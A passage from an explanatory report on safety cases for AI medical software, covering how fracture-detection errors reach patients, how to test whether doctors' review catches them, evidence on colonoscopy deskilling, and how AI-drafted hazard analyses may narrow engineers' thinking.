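The late result is accurate but hazardous because it arrives after the doctor has decided. The omitted result is hazardous because of a design flaw. When the analysis fails, the panel shows the same words it shows for a healthy hip, but without a percentage. The false zeros in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool were a similar fault.

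The tests should simulate shifts in which doctors can examine a patient played by an actor, or at least read the examination findings. Otherwise doctors would lose their best independent evidence. Some doctors should see the same cases without the software, because doctors would miss some of these fractures anyway. Displaying 60% to some doctors and 98% to others for the same X-rays would show how much the percentage changes their response.

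### An error that moves from first to last

Suppose that the tests give the following results:

| Error | Times a year | Share of patients sent home | Patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Wrong but confident | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Late | 20 | 40% | 8 |

The omitted result is the most serious problem. Suppose the manufacturer changes the message after a failed analysis from "No fracture found" to "Not analysed". Doctors then read those X-rays as they would without the software and send 15% of the patients home. That is six patients a year instead of 20, so the omitted result goes from the most serious problem to the least serious. An analyst who rated only the software's failure would have given it the same rating both times, because the software fails equally often in both cases.

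The radiologist's review reduces all of these numbers, but perhaps not equally. If radiologists usually miss 10% of fractures, we might expect them to miss only one or two of the 14 patients sent home after a confident error. But these are faint fractures that the software and the doctor have already missed. If the radiologist also sees "No fracture found (98%)", the miss rate might be 50%, which would leave seven patients untreated. The calculation should therefore use the radiologist's miss rate for cases that the doctor has already missed:

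chance that both miss = chance that the doctor misses × chance that the radiologist misses, given that the doctor has

### Evidence that human review works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The statement "a doctor reviews every result" is not evidence that the review stops errors. To count the review as a barrier, the manufacturer or hospital needs to show that reviewers catch realistic errors, at realistic rates, under working conditions and over time.

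The best errors to test with are ones the software has made, not extreme ones like the unsafe doses in the sepsis simulation. A fracture the software misses may be faint enough for a doctor to miss too, so a test with obvious fractures would make the doctor's check look better than it is.

Realistic error rates matter because people may check less carefully when errors are rare, but low error rates also make testing slow. The fracture software makes 20 confident errors a year, so observing 100 would take five years. The hospitals could instead add 100 X-rays with known misses to the doctors' normal work over a year, taking them from past patients so that nobody goes untreated. Confident errors would still make up only about 1.2% of the X-rays. If doctors accepted 70 of the 100, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate would be about 60% to 78%. This would test only how doctors read the image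 and the message, since there is no patient to examine, so the hospitals would still need the simulated shifts.

Performance can also change during a working day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. In about half of them, software marked possible growths on the screen. With the software, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 49.9% of the first three procedures on their daily schedule but only 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. A test that covered only the start of the day would therefore have overstated the software's benefit. Patients later in the day may have differed from earlier ones, but a hospital can deal with this uncertainty by testing whole shifts.

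### Whether reviewers keep their skills

When software misses something, the reviewer has to find it without help. A review that works when the software is new may get worse if reviewers lose practice.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that looked for this effect at four centres. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures without the software, they found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

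This is an early warning, but it does not prove that the software reduced the doctors' skills. The two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation, and although the researchers adjusted for several differences, others may remain. It is unclear whether all the patients in the later group were randomly assigned to it. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. Sánchez adds that seasonal changes or other trends could explain the result.

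A newer trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

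| Doctors | Before | With software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill might be temporary. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline while doctors continued to use AI. Those doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could have hidden some loss.

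These studies measured how well doctors work without software, not how often they catch its errors. Still, a hospital that relies on human review should measure its reviewers' unaided performance before it introduces the software and repeat the test regularly. Without the first measurement, it cannot tell whether they have got worse.

### Safety engineers who use AI

The engineers who write hazard analyses also use AI. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an AI-written draft can narrow an engineer's thinking in four ways. The draft influences which kinds of hazard seem relevant. Checking its contents leaves less time to look for what it omits. Engineers may doubt a hazard they found if the AI did not find it too. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

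The paper presents a theory without testing it experimentally. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying the AI's draft, but does not measure it. Siddique also assumes that the effects multiply. If three of them each left engineers with 80% of their ability to find missing hazards, together they would leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Siddique argues that multiplying makes the total loss far larger than adding would suggest, but in this example adding the three 20% losses gives 60%, while multiplying gives about 49%.

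The basic concern is still plausible because it closely resembles what happened to mammogram readers. Suppose an AI drafts the log for the fracture software and lists "misses a fracture" but not "shows 'No fracture found' after a failed analysis". An engineer can check every line of the draft and find nothing wrong.

Siddique suggests that engineers could do their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they missed, or that engineers and the AI could work separately and combine their results. Both arrangements keep the AI's draft from shaping the engineers' first list of hazards. Another option is to use AI only for supporting tasks such as formatting. A company could test which arrangement works best by having the AI omit some known hazards and counting how many the engineers' final analysis includes.
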